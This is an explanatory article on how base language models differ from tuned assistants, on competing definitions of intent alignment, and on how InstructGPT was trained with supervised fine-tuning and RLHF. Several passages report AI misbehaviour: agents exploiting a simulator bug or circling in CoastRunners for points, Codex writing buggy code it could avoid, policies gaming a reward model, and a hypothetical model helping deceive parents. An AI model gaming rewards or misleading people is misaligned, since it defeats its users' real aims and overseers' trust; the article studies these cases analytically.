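# Alignment to user intent, instruction following and capability in language models

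## What does a language model learn before it is tuned?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models, and developers build them in two phases. In pretraining, the first and usually larger phase, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. All the training that follows is called post-training. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

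Developers may tune a base model to know and do more, to follow instructions, or to do what its user wants, including what the user left unsaid. Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others. The pretraining objective helps explain why.

### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens of English at about 75 words.

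The model itself is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given some text, the calculation yields a probability for every token that could come next. In training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that really does come next, and shifts the parameters slightly so that this token would have been more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection. Written out, the quantity that training pushes down is the average

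$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the true token after seeing the ones before it. This is the loss. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a token at one in a hundred adds about 4.6, so surprises are expensive.

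Most of the history that follows starts with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60 percent of the training mix came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, another 22 percent from a second web collection, and the rest from books and English Wikipedia.

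Learning anything that helps a language model predict text lowers its pretraining loss. This includes spelling and grammar, facts (such as the word after "the capital of Romania is"), the usual order of a recipe, and the way an English sentence lines up with its French translation. The model therefore learns many things that nobody set out to teach it. However, the loss does not measure whether an answer is useful, and it favours a correct answer only when that answer is also the likely next text.

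To generate text with the trained model, a program gives it some opening text (the prompt), picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. The result is a continuation of the prompt.

### Why a base model may answer a request with more requests

A base model continues a user's request as if it were the opening of a document, so the reply the user expects is only one of the things that could come next.

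In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with human feedback. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post announcing it, includes a sample of GPT-3's response to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced four more requests. The first was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and the others asked for similar explanations of relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered that "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", then sent the pictures back to earth for everyone to see, as quoted in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

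GPT-3's output seems quite reasonable as a continuation of the prompt, though absurd as a reply. A line like the prompt could easily appear in a list of classroom exercises or essay topics, where the next line would be another exercise. The four lines GPT-3 produced keep the imperative, the six-year-old and the popular science theme. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, told Axios that the model was guessing a pattern as if the words were on a random webpage.

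In this example, GPT-3 produced a list when the user wanted an explanation. That is not evidence that it lacked the facts about the moon landing or could not have put them simply. The example is also a single sample that OpenAI picked to promote a new product, so we can't infer from it how often GPT-3 behaved this way.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that training a base model on good textbooks would not necessarily make it continue a question with the correct answer, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. For example, an author may give a tempting wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then explain the mistake. A base model that continues a question with option C and then adds that C is incorrect has reproduced this pattern faithfully. Chan and colleagues found real cases in an open pretraining collection, including a passage on a common mistake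 in applying supply and demand.

Some researchers conclude that we should not read a base model's output as an attempt at the right answer. This seems correct as a warning against reading test scores too simply, but likely text is still often correct, as GPT-3's results on factual questions show.

### Bringing out a task with examples

A user can exploit the overlap by writing a document in which the wanted answer is the likely continuation. In few-shot prompting, for example, the prompt might contain three requests for explanations, each followed by a short, simple explanation, and end with the request about the moon landing. An explanation is then a much more likely continuation than another request.

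Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contained only a plain-language instruction. The one-shot setting added one worked example, and the few-shot setting added as many as would fit, typically between 10 and 100. The parameters stayed the same throughout, so any improvement from one setting to the next came from the prompt.

LAMBADA, one of the tests Brown and colleagues used, asks for the last word of a passage. A base model has no way to tell that the answer must be exactly one word, so it spreads its probability over longer continuations that are also good English. Brown and colleagues recast the test as filling in blanks, with solved examples such as "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". With several of these examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.4 percent. A single example lowered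 accuracy, and they suggest that the model needed several to recognise the pattern.

The same paper gives these scores for GPT-3:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (% correct) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions, factual questions (% correct) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
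| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one by a human translator. The clearest evidence is in the Romanian row, where one translated example nearly doubled the score and 64 examples added hardly anything more. A model can't learn Romanian from one sentence pair, so it could already translate from Romanian after pretraining, and the example made it clear that a translation should come next. The WebQuestions result supports the same conclusion, since a few sample questions can't contain the answers to all the others. Brown and colleagues suspect that the style of those questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model and that the examples helped it adapt.

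Results like these are the reason to distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do under the best prompting or light tuning, from what it does when someone simply asks. Getting a model to show a capability it already has is called elicitation, and few-shot prompting is the form that takes the least effort.

Examples in a prompt can't bring out an ability the model lacks. On LAMBADA, the few-shot format lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in the series by almost 20 percent. GPT-3's translation from English into Romanian, the reverse of the direction in the table, scored no higher than 21.0 BLEU however many examples it had. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, which is chance level, and rephrasing the prompt did not help. Such failures are hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the researchers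 may not have found the prompt that elicits it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, accordingly ties the method's success to both the quality of the prompt and the abilities of the pretrained model.

It is less clear why the method works. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task afresh from the examples or recognises one that it met in pretraining. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) favours something close to recognition. A document usually stays the same kind of text throughout, as a biography does, so to predict well a model has to work out from the opening what kind of document it is reading. It can infer what the examples in a prompt have in common in the same way. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text with this structure, and the models became capable of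 few-shot learning. In some cases they did better with no examples than with some, much as GPT-3 did on LAMBADA. Artificial text is very different from web text, so the experiment shows that this mechanism can produce few-shot learning, but not how much of GPT-3's behaviour it explains.

### What may follow pretraining

Few-shot prompting puts the work on the user, who has to compose a suitable document for every task. Post-training moves that work to the developer. OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out, had three stages that still supply much of the field's vocabulary:

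- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** continues the training on examples of the desired output. For an assistant these are requests paired with good responses, which labelers (people whom the developer pays to write or compare responses) may write by hand.
- **Reward modelling** starts from comparisons. Labelers say which of several responses to a prompt they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score how much people would prefer a given response.
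- **Reinforcement learning** lets the language model produce responses of its own and adjusts its parameters so that responses with high scores become more probable. When the scores come from a reward model built on human comparisons, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Developers now vary the sequence of tuning stages. Among the open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, Apertus 1.5 8B went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization, and a final alignment stage, in that order. Direct preference optimization trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. One version of another model, OLMo 3 7B, skipped SFT and started reinforcement learning from the base model.

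Most people never use a base model. OpenAI sold access to one called davinci-002, which its *davinci-002* page describes as "not trained with instruction following", but its *Deprecations* page set the model's shutdown for 28 September 2026. Other developers still publish their base models, in which the behaviour that precedes tuning is easy to find. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, produced gibberish when given prompts in the format that chat assistants use, with special markers around each speaker's turn, because it could not parse the markers. The researchers had to use plain text that began with an instruction to answer the question instead.

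However, current base models are often less raw than GPT-3 was. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers keep the next-token objective but change the text, adding mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and sometimes instructions with responses. Even a small share of instruction data, around 1 percent of the training samples, reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later. A recent base model that answers a plain question may therefore have been trained on many questions with answers in that form, so its behavior is weak evidence of what prediction of ordinary web text would have produced.

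### Benchmarks, and what size does not fix

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. SuperGLUE, for instance, combines eight tests of language understanding. GPT-3, given 32 examples per task in its prompt, averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned for the tasks, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system of the time averaged 89.0. Such scores reliably measure ability only if the test questions were not in the model's training data. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the overlaps from GPT-3's training text, but a bug in their filter left some in, and they had to estimate the effect afterwards.

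The scoring rule also matters. For multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues placed each possible answer after the prompt, had the model compute each answer's probability, and counted the most probable one as its choice. The model did not have to write anything, so a base model can do well on such a test and still respond with a list of further questions when a user simply types the same question.

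Larger models do better on most of these measures. Brown and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that loss fell smoothly and benchmark scores rose as they used more computation. Zero-shot scores rose too, so size does help with plain instructions to some extent. But few-shot scores rose faster, and the gap between the two often widened as the models grew. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models make better use of examples. It also means that the gap between what a model can do and what it does when asked without examples can widen as the model grows.

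The pretraining loss does not discourage a model from following one exercise with another instead of answering the first. A larger model predicts web pages better, including pages that list exercises one after another. Ouyang and colleagues write that making language models bigger does not in itself make them better at following a user's intent. In their study, labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

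## What do intent alignment, instruction following and capability mean?

Suppose a teacher pastes a 300-word letter to parents about a school trip into a language model and types "Shorten this to under 60 words." The instruction includes a task and a limit, but not the teacher's reason, which is presumably that parents have not been reading the long letter. It also leaves out which details must stay, such as the date, the meeting place and the deadline for returning the consent form.

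Capability is whether the model could write a good short letter at all, under the best prompting or after light tuning. Instruction following is whether it carries out the stated task within the stated limit. Intent alignment is whether it is trying to do what the teacher wants, including what the teacher did not type. The texts that define these terms differ on some points, especially on whether an honest mistake counts as misalignment.

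### Behaving as intended, and trying to

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They were writing about reinforcement learning agents in general, which repeatedly take an action and receive an observation. An agent's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its next action based on its past actions and observations. The user can tell the agent what they want, for example by demonstrating it or by scoring the agent's attempts. A policy solves the alignment problem if it produces behaviour that accords with the user's intentions.

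Leike and colleagues define alignment in terms of the user's intentions because most useful tasks, such as answering someone's email, don't come with a score the way a video game does. A score can also go up in ways that nobody wanted. They contrast Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour, with an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator. Both are surprising ways of doing well, and we can tell that the move is brilliant and the exploit is cheating only if we know what the user intended.

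This definition is about behaviour, while *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) emphasises motive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, calls an AI A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares it to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned.

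In Christiano's example, the assistant thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the assistant was trying to do what H wanted, but was mistaken about what that was. Knowing H better would improve the assistant without making it more aligned. The same trip looks like a failure under Leike and colleagues' wording, since H did not intend to get apples.

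An aligned assistant would also be trying to do what H wants when it decides whether to ask H a question. Christiano suggests that it should weigh how important the decision is to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. If the teacher's letter gave two different dates for the trip, the assistant would be right to interrupt H and ask about them.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property by the more specific name "intent alignment". He had admitted in the original post that the definition was extremely imprecise. It's unclear what "trying" means for an AI system, and we can't infer what a system is trying to do just from what it was optimised for. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but people aren't motivated to have as many descendants as possible. Christiano thought "what H wants" was even more problematic. There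 is also no obvious limit to how wrong an aligned system may be. A system that tries to do what its user wants, but is badly mistaken about what that is, could look from the outside just like one that is pursuing something else.

### Instructions, intentions and what lies beyond them

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) set out six candidates for what an AI should be aligned with and found problems with each.

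| Goal of alignment | The AI does what... | Main problem, according to Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose |
| Expressed intentions | the person means it to do | People can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that harm them, and want less when they are used to having little |
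| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to harm someone |
| Interests | is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest |
| Values | it morally ought to do, by a person's or society's standards | People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them |

Instruction following belongs in the first row and intent alignment mostly in the second. Gabriel illustrates the difference with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also mentions an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles indefinitely, scoring highly but never finishing the race.

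Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that AI should not follow instructions extremely literally. He thinks that closing the remaining gap, which he calls the "instruction-intention gap", may require a complete model of human language, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. For example, a person who knows how schools work and is asked to shorten a letter about a school trip would keep the date, because the letter is useless without it.

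Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave a more practical definition in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Working at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, they called an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely and asks for details it needs. It may also redirect an ill-informed request, such as by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is right about 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence, and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless assistant is not offensive and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues admitted that all these criteria are somewhat subjective, and said that whoever deploys an AI is responsible for the definition of alignment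 they use.

In an appendix, they describe alignment more abstractly, as the overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. Agent A is maximally aligned with agent B if A's only desire is to see B's desires satisfied. A may still act against B's desires because it has a mistaken belief or can't do what it intends. This agrees with Christiano about the apples. But the same appendix describes a helpful assistant as one that always tries to do what is in people's best interests, which is Gabriel's fifth row. What people want and what is best for them often differ, so an assistant has to treat a request for a cigarette advertisement or a crash diet quite differently depending on which it serves.

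Askell and colleagues also considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions in the way people intended. This would have come closest to naming instruction following as a separate goal. In the version with three criteria, instruction following is part of being helpful.

### Explicit and implicit intentions in InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues adopted Leike and colleagues' aim of making a model act according to the user's intentions, and used criteria similar to Askell's to evaluate whether they had achieved it. They divided intentions into explicit ones, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and not being biased, toxic or otherwise harmful.

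A user can also make a task clear without giving an instruction. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, a user who wants a story about a frog might ask for it directly, supply two frog stories as examples, or write the opening of one. The labelers who produced the training data had to infer what the user wanted and skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

The labelers had not written these prompts, so they had to guess the users' intentions from the text. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's guess may differ from what the user meant. They accurately describe their target as "inferred user intention".

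The implicit half of their division mixes what the user wants with protection of other people. Truthfulness is a good example of an implicit want, since nearly everyone who asks a factual question wants a true answer. Harmlessness is different, because someone who asks for a cruel message to send to a colleague does not implicitly want a kind one. A refusal might well be right, but for the colleague's sake. It seems clearer to reserve "implicit intent" for what the user would want for their own sake, and to treat protection of other people as a separate limit on what the model does for the user.

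### A test for telling misalignment from inability

A model may give a bad answer because it can't give a better one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) proposed a way to distinguish such cases from misalignment. The paper introduced Codex, a series of OpenAI models made by further training GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on public code from GitHub.

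Training on code from GitHub added a lot of capability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with automatic tests, the largest Codex model solved 28.8 percent at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. But the training objective was still to predict the next token.

Chen and colleagues wanted to apply Christiano's idea to these models, but found it unclear to what extent language models have intentions. They thought Codex was better described as "trying" to continue the prompt in a way that matches its training data than as trying to help the user. If so, it should continue confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, even when it could do better. Informally, they call a system misaligned if it is "capable" of doing something we want but "chooses" not to (quotation marks in the original), and incompetent if it lacks the ability.

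Their more precise version starts with capability. A model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. Either of the following is enough to show this:

- Someone can get the model to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, by altering the model's internals, or by another method that draws on abilities already there instead of adding new ones.
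- The model is capable of some other task that it could not do without being able to do this one.

Now suppose that the model outputs B when the user would prefer A. The model is intent misaligned if both of these conditions hold:

1. It is capable of outputting A instead.
2. It is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

The assistant who bought apples does not meet the second condition if it could not tell that H wanted oranges. Chen and colleagues present the two conditions as sufficient for misalignment, so a model that does not meet them may still be misaligned in some other way. Combined with the informal version, though, the conditions mean that a bad output counts against a model's alignment only if the model could have given the better one and could tell that the user wanted it.

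The test replaces "trying" with a comparison between what the model did and what it could have done. Researchers can investigate this by experiment, without having to look for a motive inside the model.

### Codex and the buggy prompts

Chen and colleagues ran such an experiment using 158 of the HumanEval problems. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. They then built several versions of the prompt for each problem:

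- three other problems with correct solutions, then the new problem
- three other problems with subtly buggy solutions, then the new problem
- the new problem alone.

Some prompts also contained a comment, just before the new problem, instructing the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

A programmer could easily miss the bugs. One of the sample problems asks for a function that lists the planets between any two named planets. The buggy solution runs without any error message and works for Mercury and Uranus, but given Earth and Mercury it returns an empty list instead of Venus, because it only handles pairs in which the first planet is nearer the Sun.

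Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, even on the same problems. The gap grew with model size. Instructing Codex to write correct code helped a little but did not eliminate the gap. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of writing.

The results after correct examples are good evidence for the first condition, because they show the model could produce better code than it did. The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model was capable of telling when the user wanted correct code, because they assumed they could easily fine-tune it to detect the instruction to write correct code. That assumption is quite plausible, but they did not report testing it.

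They also considered another explanation, that the buggy code was so unlike the training data that the model really couldn't write good code after such a prompt. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub has plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs, such as off-by-one errors. Their reasoning is plausible, but it relies on what GitHub contains rather than on a measurement of the model.

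Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, as developers scaled up data, parameters and training time. Their models had not been tuned on human preferences, so the expectation applies to models trained on code only by next-token prediction. They named RLHF as one possible remedy. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes a similar tension between the incentives created by pretraining and the constraints imposed by alignment methods, which can lead coding models to exploit signals in their context in ways that conflict with intended behaviour.

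### The teacher's letter in four versions

The same distinctions apply to the teacher's request. Here are four things that a model might do with it:

| Response | Capability | Instruction | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A garbled letter, whatever the prompt and after light tuning | Apparently lacking | Not followed | No evidence of misalignment |
| Another paragraph for the long letter, from a model that shortens letters well when given examples | Present | Not followed | Not served |
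| 52 well-written words that leave out the consent deadline | Present | Followed | Not served |
| 57 words with the date, place and deadline | Present | Followed | Served |

In the first case, the teacher needs a more capable model, and better alignment would not help. The model only "apparently" lacks the ability, since a better prompt might still bring it out.

The second case resembles GPT-3's response to the question about the moon landing. The model writes a good short letter when given examples, so it meets the first Codex condition. To check the second, a researcher could lightly tune the model to sort prompts by whether they ask for a shorter or a longer text. If the model learned this easily, the extra paragraph would count as misalignment.

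The third response follows the wording of the request, since it shortens the letter to fewer than 60 words, but it doesn't tell parents when to return the form. Whether the model is misaligned depends on why it left out the deadline. Suppose we show the same model the long letter and ask which facts parents need to act on. If it lists the deadline, then it could tell that the deadline mattered, at least when the question drew attention to it, and could have kept it in. If no amount of prompting or light tuning gets it to pick out the deadline, the omission is a failure of understanding, and so of capability.

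The fourth response satisfies both the instruction and its purpose, but sometimes that isn't possible. If the essential facts need 66 words, the model could go over the limit and say so, drop a fact, or ask. Going over might be fine for an email but useless for a fixed-size box in the school newsletter. Intent alignment doesn't give a model licence to ignore instructions, because what someone literally asks for is usually the best evidence of what they want. A model needs good evidence that they want something else before it overrides the request.

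### Is working out what someone wants a capability?

Working out what a user wants counts as a capability under the Codex test, because the test's second condition is about what a model is capable of distinguishing. The other authors mostly treat it this way too. Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They reason that most humans learn what others intend, and that machine learning, given enough labelled data, has succeeded with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. Christiano explicitly says that learning more about H, the person being helped, improves the assistant's knowledge and not its alignment.

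Acting on the knowledge once the model has it isn't a capability. A model could predict perfectly which letter the teacher would prefer and still produce a different one, much as Codex wrote bugs that it could have avoided.

One consequence is that users may find a new model more helpful simply because it is better at guessing what they mean. Another is that the same output can be a sign of misalignment in one model but not in another. A small model that leaves out the deadline may have been unable to recognise its importance, while a large model that writes the same 52 words probably could have. This helps explain the finding that the Codex gap grew with model size, since a bad answer falls further short of what a more capable model could have done. Christiano notes that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with its operator, asking whether it is aligned may not be meaningful.

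This division arguably makes failures of understanding sound less serious than they are, since the parents miss the deadline either way. Christiano defends it by saying that the problems he leaves out are less urgent and probably need very different techniques, though he grants that a broader definition would also be defensible. The definitions seem best suited to different purposes. Leike and colleagues' definition, based on whether a model's behaviour accords with users' intentions, is useful for judging whether a product works for them. The narrower definitions are more useful for deciding how to fix the product, because they distinguish a model that misunderstood from one that understood and did something else.

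### Whose intentions?

Now suppose the school trip is optional, and the teacher asks for a version of the letter that makes it sound compulsory so that more families will pay. A model that writes this letter well is capable, follows the instruction and does what its user wants, but it also helps deceive the parents.

Leike and colleagues set such cases aside. They considered one agent and one user, and left open whose preferences an agent should serve, how to trade off different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey. Christiano likewise separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from figuring out which thing is right.

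Other writers think a full account of alignment has to include these questions. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, so an AI that promotes them can cause bad outcomes. It treats alignment with a single operator as a possible stepping stone towards "social value alignment". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also consider the preferences, goals and well-being of people other than the user. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) adopts Gabriel's list and makes human values its main goal.

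Gabriel favours aligning AI with moral principles, partly because principles can let users direct the AI while limiting what they may ask for. He cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless it would harm someone else. Under that principle, the model would shorten the teacher's letter but not falsify it. Since people reasonably disagree about morality, Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing the principles, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines.

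Askell and colleagues, who define alignment as overlap, reach a similar conclusion. Any two people have some conflicting desires or values, so a single AI very likely can't be maximally aligned with both. If one person wants help building a bomb to use against others, an assistant that refuses is less aligned with that person but more aligned with everyone else.

It isn't always obvious who the user is, either. OpenAI sold access to InstructGPT to companies that built their own products on it. Ouyang and colleagues note that such a company might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want. They also say that no one can train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once.

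Part of this disagreement is about what the word "alignment" should mean. Christiano says he has no strong view on that and only wants some term for the narrower problem. But showing that a model does what its users want does not show that it is good for anyone else, and the teacher's second letter would count as a success by the narrow definition. The narrow definition still has a practical advantage, because a researcher can show the teacher two letters and ask which one she wanted without first settling which values should govern the choice.

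## How did OpenAI train InstructGPT to do what users want?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on judgements of this kind, although paid labelers made them rather than the users who had typed the requests. Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and trained each one with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF.

### Where the prompts came from

Customers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which let their programs send text to the model and get text back. They seldom sent it instructions. A typical prompt was the beginning of a text for GPT-3 to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that stopped after the second name. OpenAI therefore first had to ask its labelers to write instructions. The labelers wrote some for any task they could think of, some with several worked examples, and some based on the uses people had described when they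 applied for access to the API.

OpenAI tuned a first model on this material and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers could try it on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The prompts used for the models in the paper came mainly from these customers. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and personal information, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and made sure that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test data.

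The three stages used different sets of prompts:

| Stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A good response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The prompts in the first row are less varied than they look, because when a labeler wrote an instruction with several worked examples, the researchers made several training prompts from it by choosing different subsets of the examples. Real customers' requests therefore influenced the rankings much more than the demonstrations.

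### What the labelers had to do

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. To select them, the researchers asked candidates to flag sensitive text and rank responses, and looked for at least 75 percent agreement with their own judgements, though they did not apply this cutoff strictly. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

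The labelers' guidelines for the final evaluation describe a helpful response as one that answers the question the user meant to ask, "even if they mis-asked it". The response should also not assume that "football" means American football, and it should ask for clarification if an instruction is too confusing. If the user wants a polite reply to an email, the response shouldn't make up that the user is busy this week but free the next.

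These aims can conflict, and the researchers changed their order of priority during the project. They told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say that the second ordering is what they really care about, but that training for it would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse.

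### Learning from demonstrations

One prompt was a request for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The labeler's demonstration was a list of the nine ingredients. During supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on pairs like this one with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, so a list of ingredients became a more likely continuation of such a request.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the full set of demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which is normally a reason to stop, but labelers rated its responses higher after further passes. A request can have many good answers, so a model can get better at answering it while getting worse at predicting the exact words a particular labeler chose. They therefore picked the final version by its score from the reward model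 rather than by how well it predicted unseen demonstrations.

### Learning from rankings

Ranking several responses is quicker than writing a good one, and rankings also cover the mistakes the model makes. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Most responses came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

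The reward model is a GPT-3 model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Training lowers this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the other response in the pair.
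- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- $E$ stands for an average over $D$, the set of human comparisons, and dividing by $\binom{K}{2}$ stops prompts with more responses from counting for more.

The difference between two scores thus gives the probability that a labeler will prefer one response to the other. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a plain shopping list and 0.2 to a list that begins with an irrelevant baking step. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 percent chance that the labeler will prefer the plain list. If she does, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If she prefers the other list, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward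 the opposite order.

The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.2, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

OpenAI's researchers also had to keep the comparisons for each prompt together. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a response ranked among nine came up in eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples and doing worse on new ones. Training on all pairs from a prompt at once fixed this and saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once.

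OpenAI used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train all three sizes of InstructGPT. Training one with 175 billion parameters was sometimes unstable.

### Learning from the reward model

In the last stage, which doesn't involve the labelers, the program picks a customer's prompt at random, the language model writes a single response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable, while limiting how much the model can change in one update. The researchers ran 256,000 of these exchanges on about 31,000 prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times.

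Training raises the following quantity:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the language model being trained, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The first average is over customers' prompts $x$ and the responses $y$ that $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ generates, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the response.

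The term with $\beta$ penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. It compares how probable the response is now with how probable it was at the start. The penalty is necessary because the reward model only imitates the labelers and was trained on a limited range of text. Without the penalty, the language model might learn to produce responses that score highly but that people dislike.

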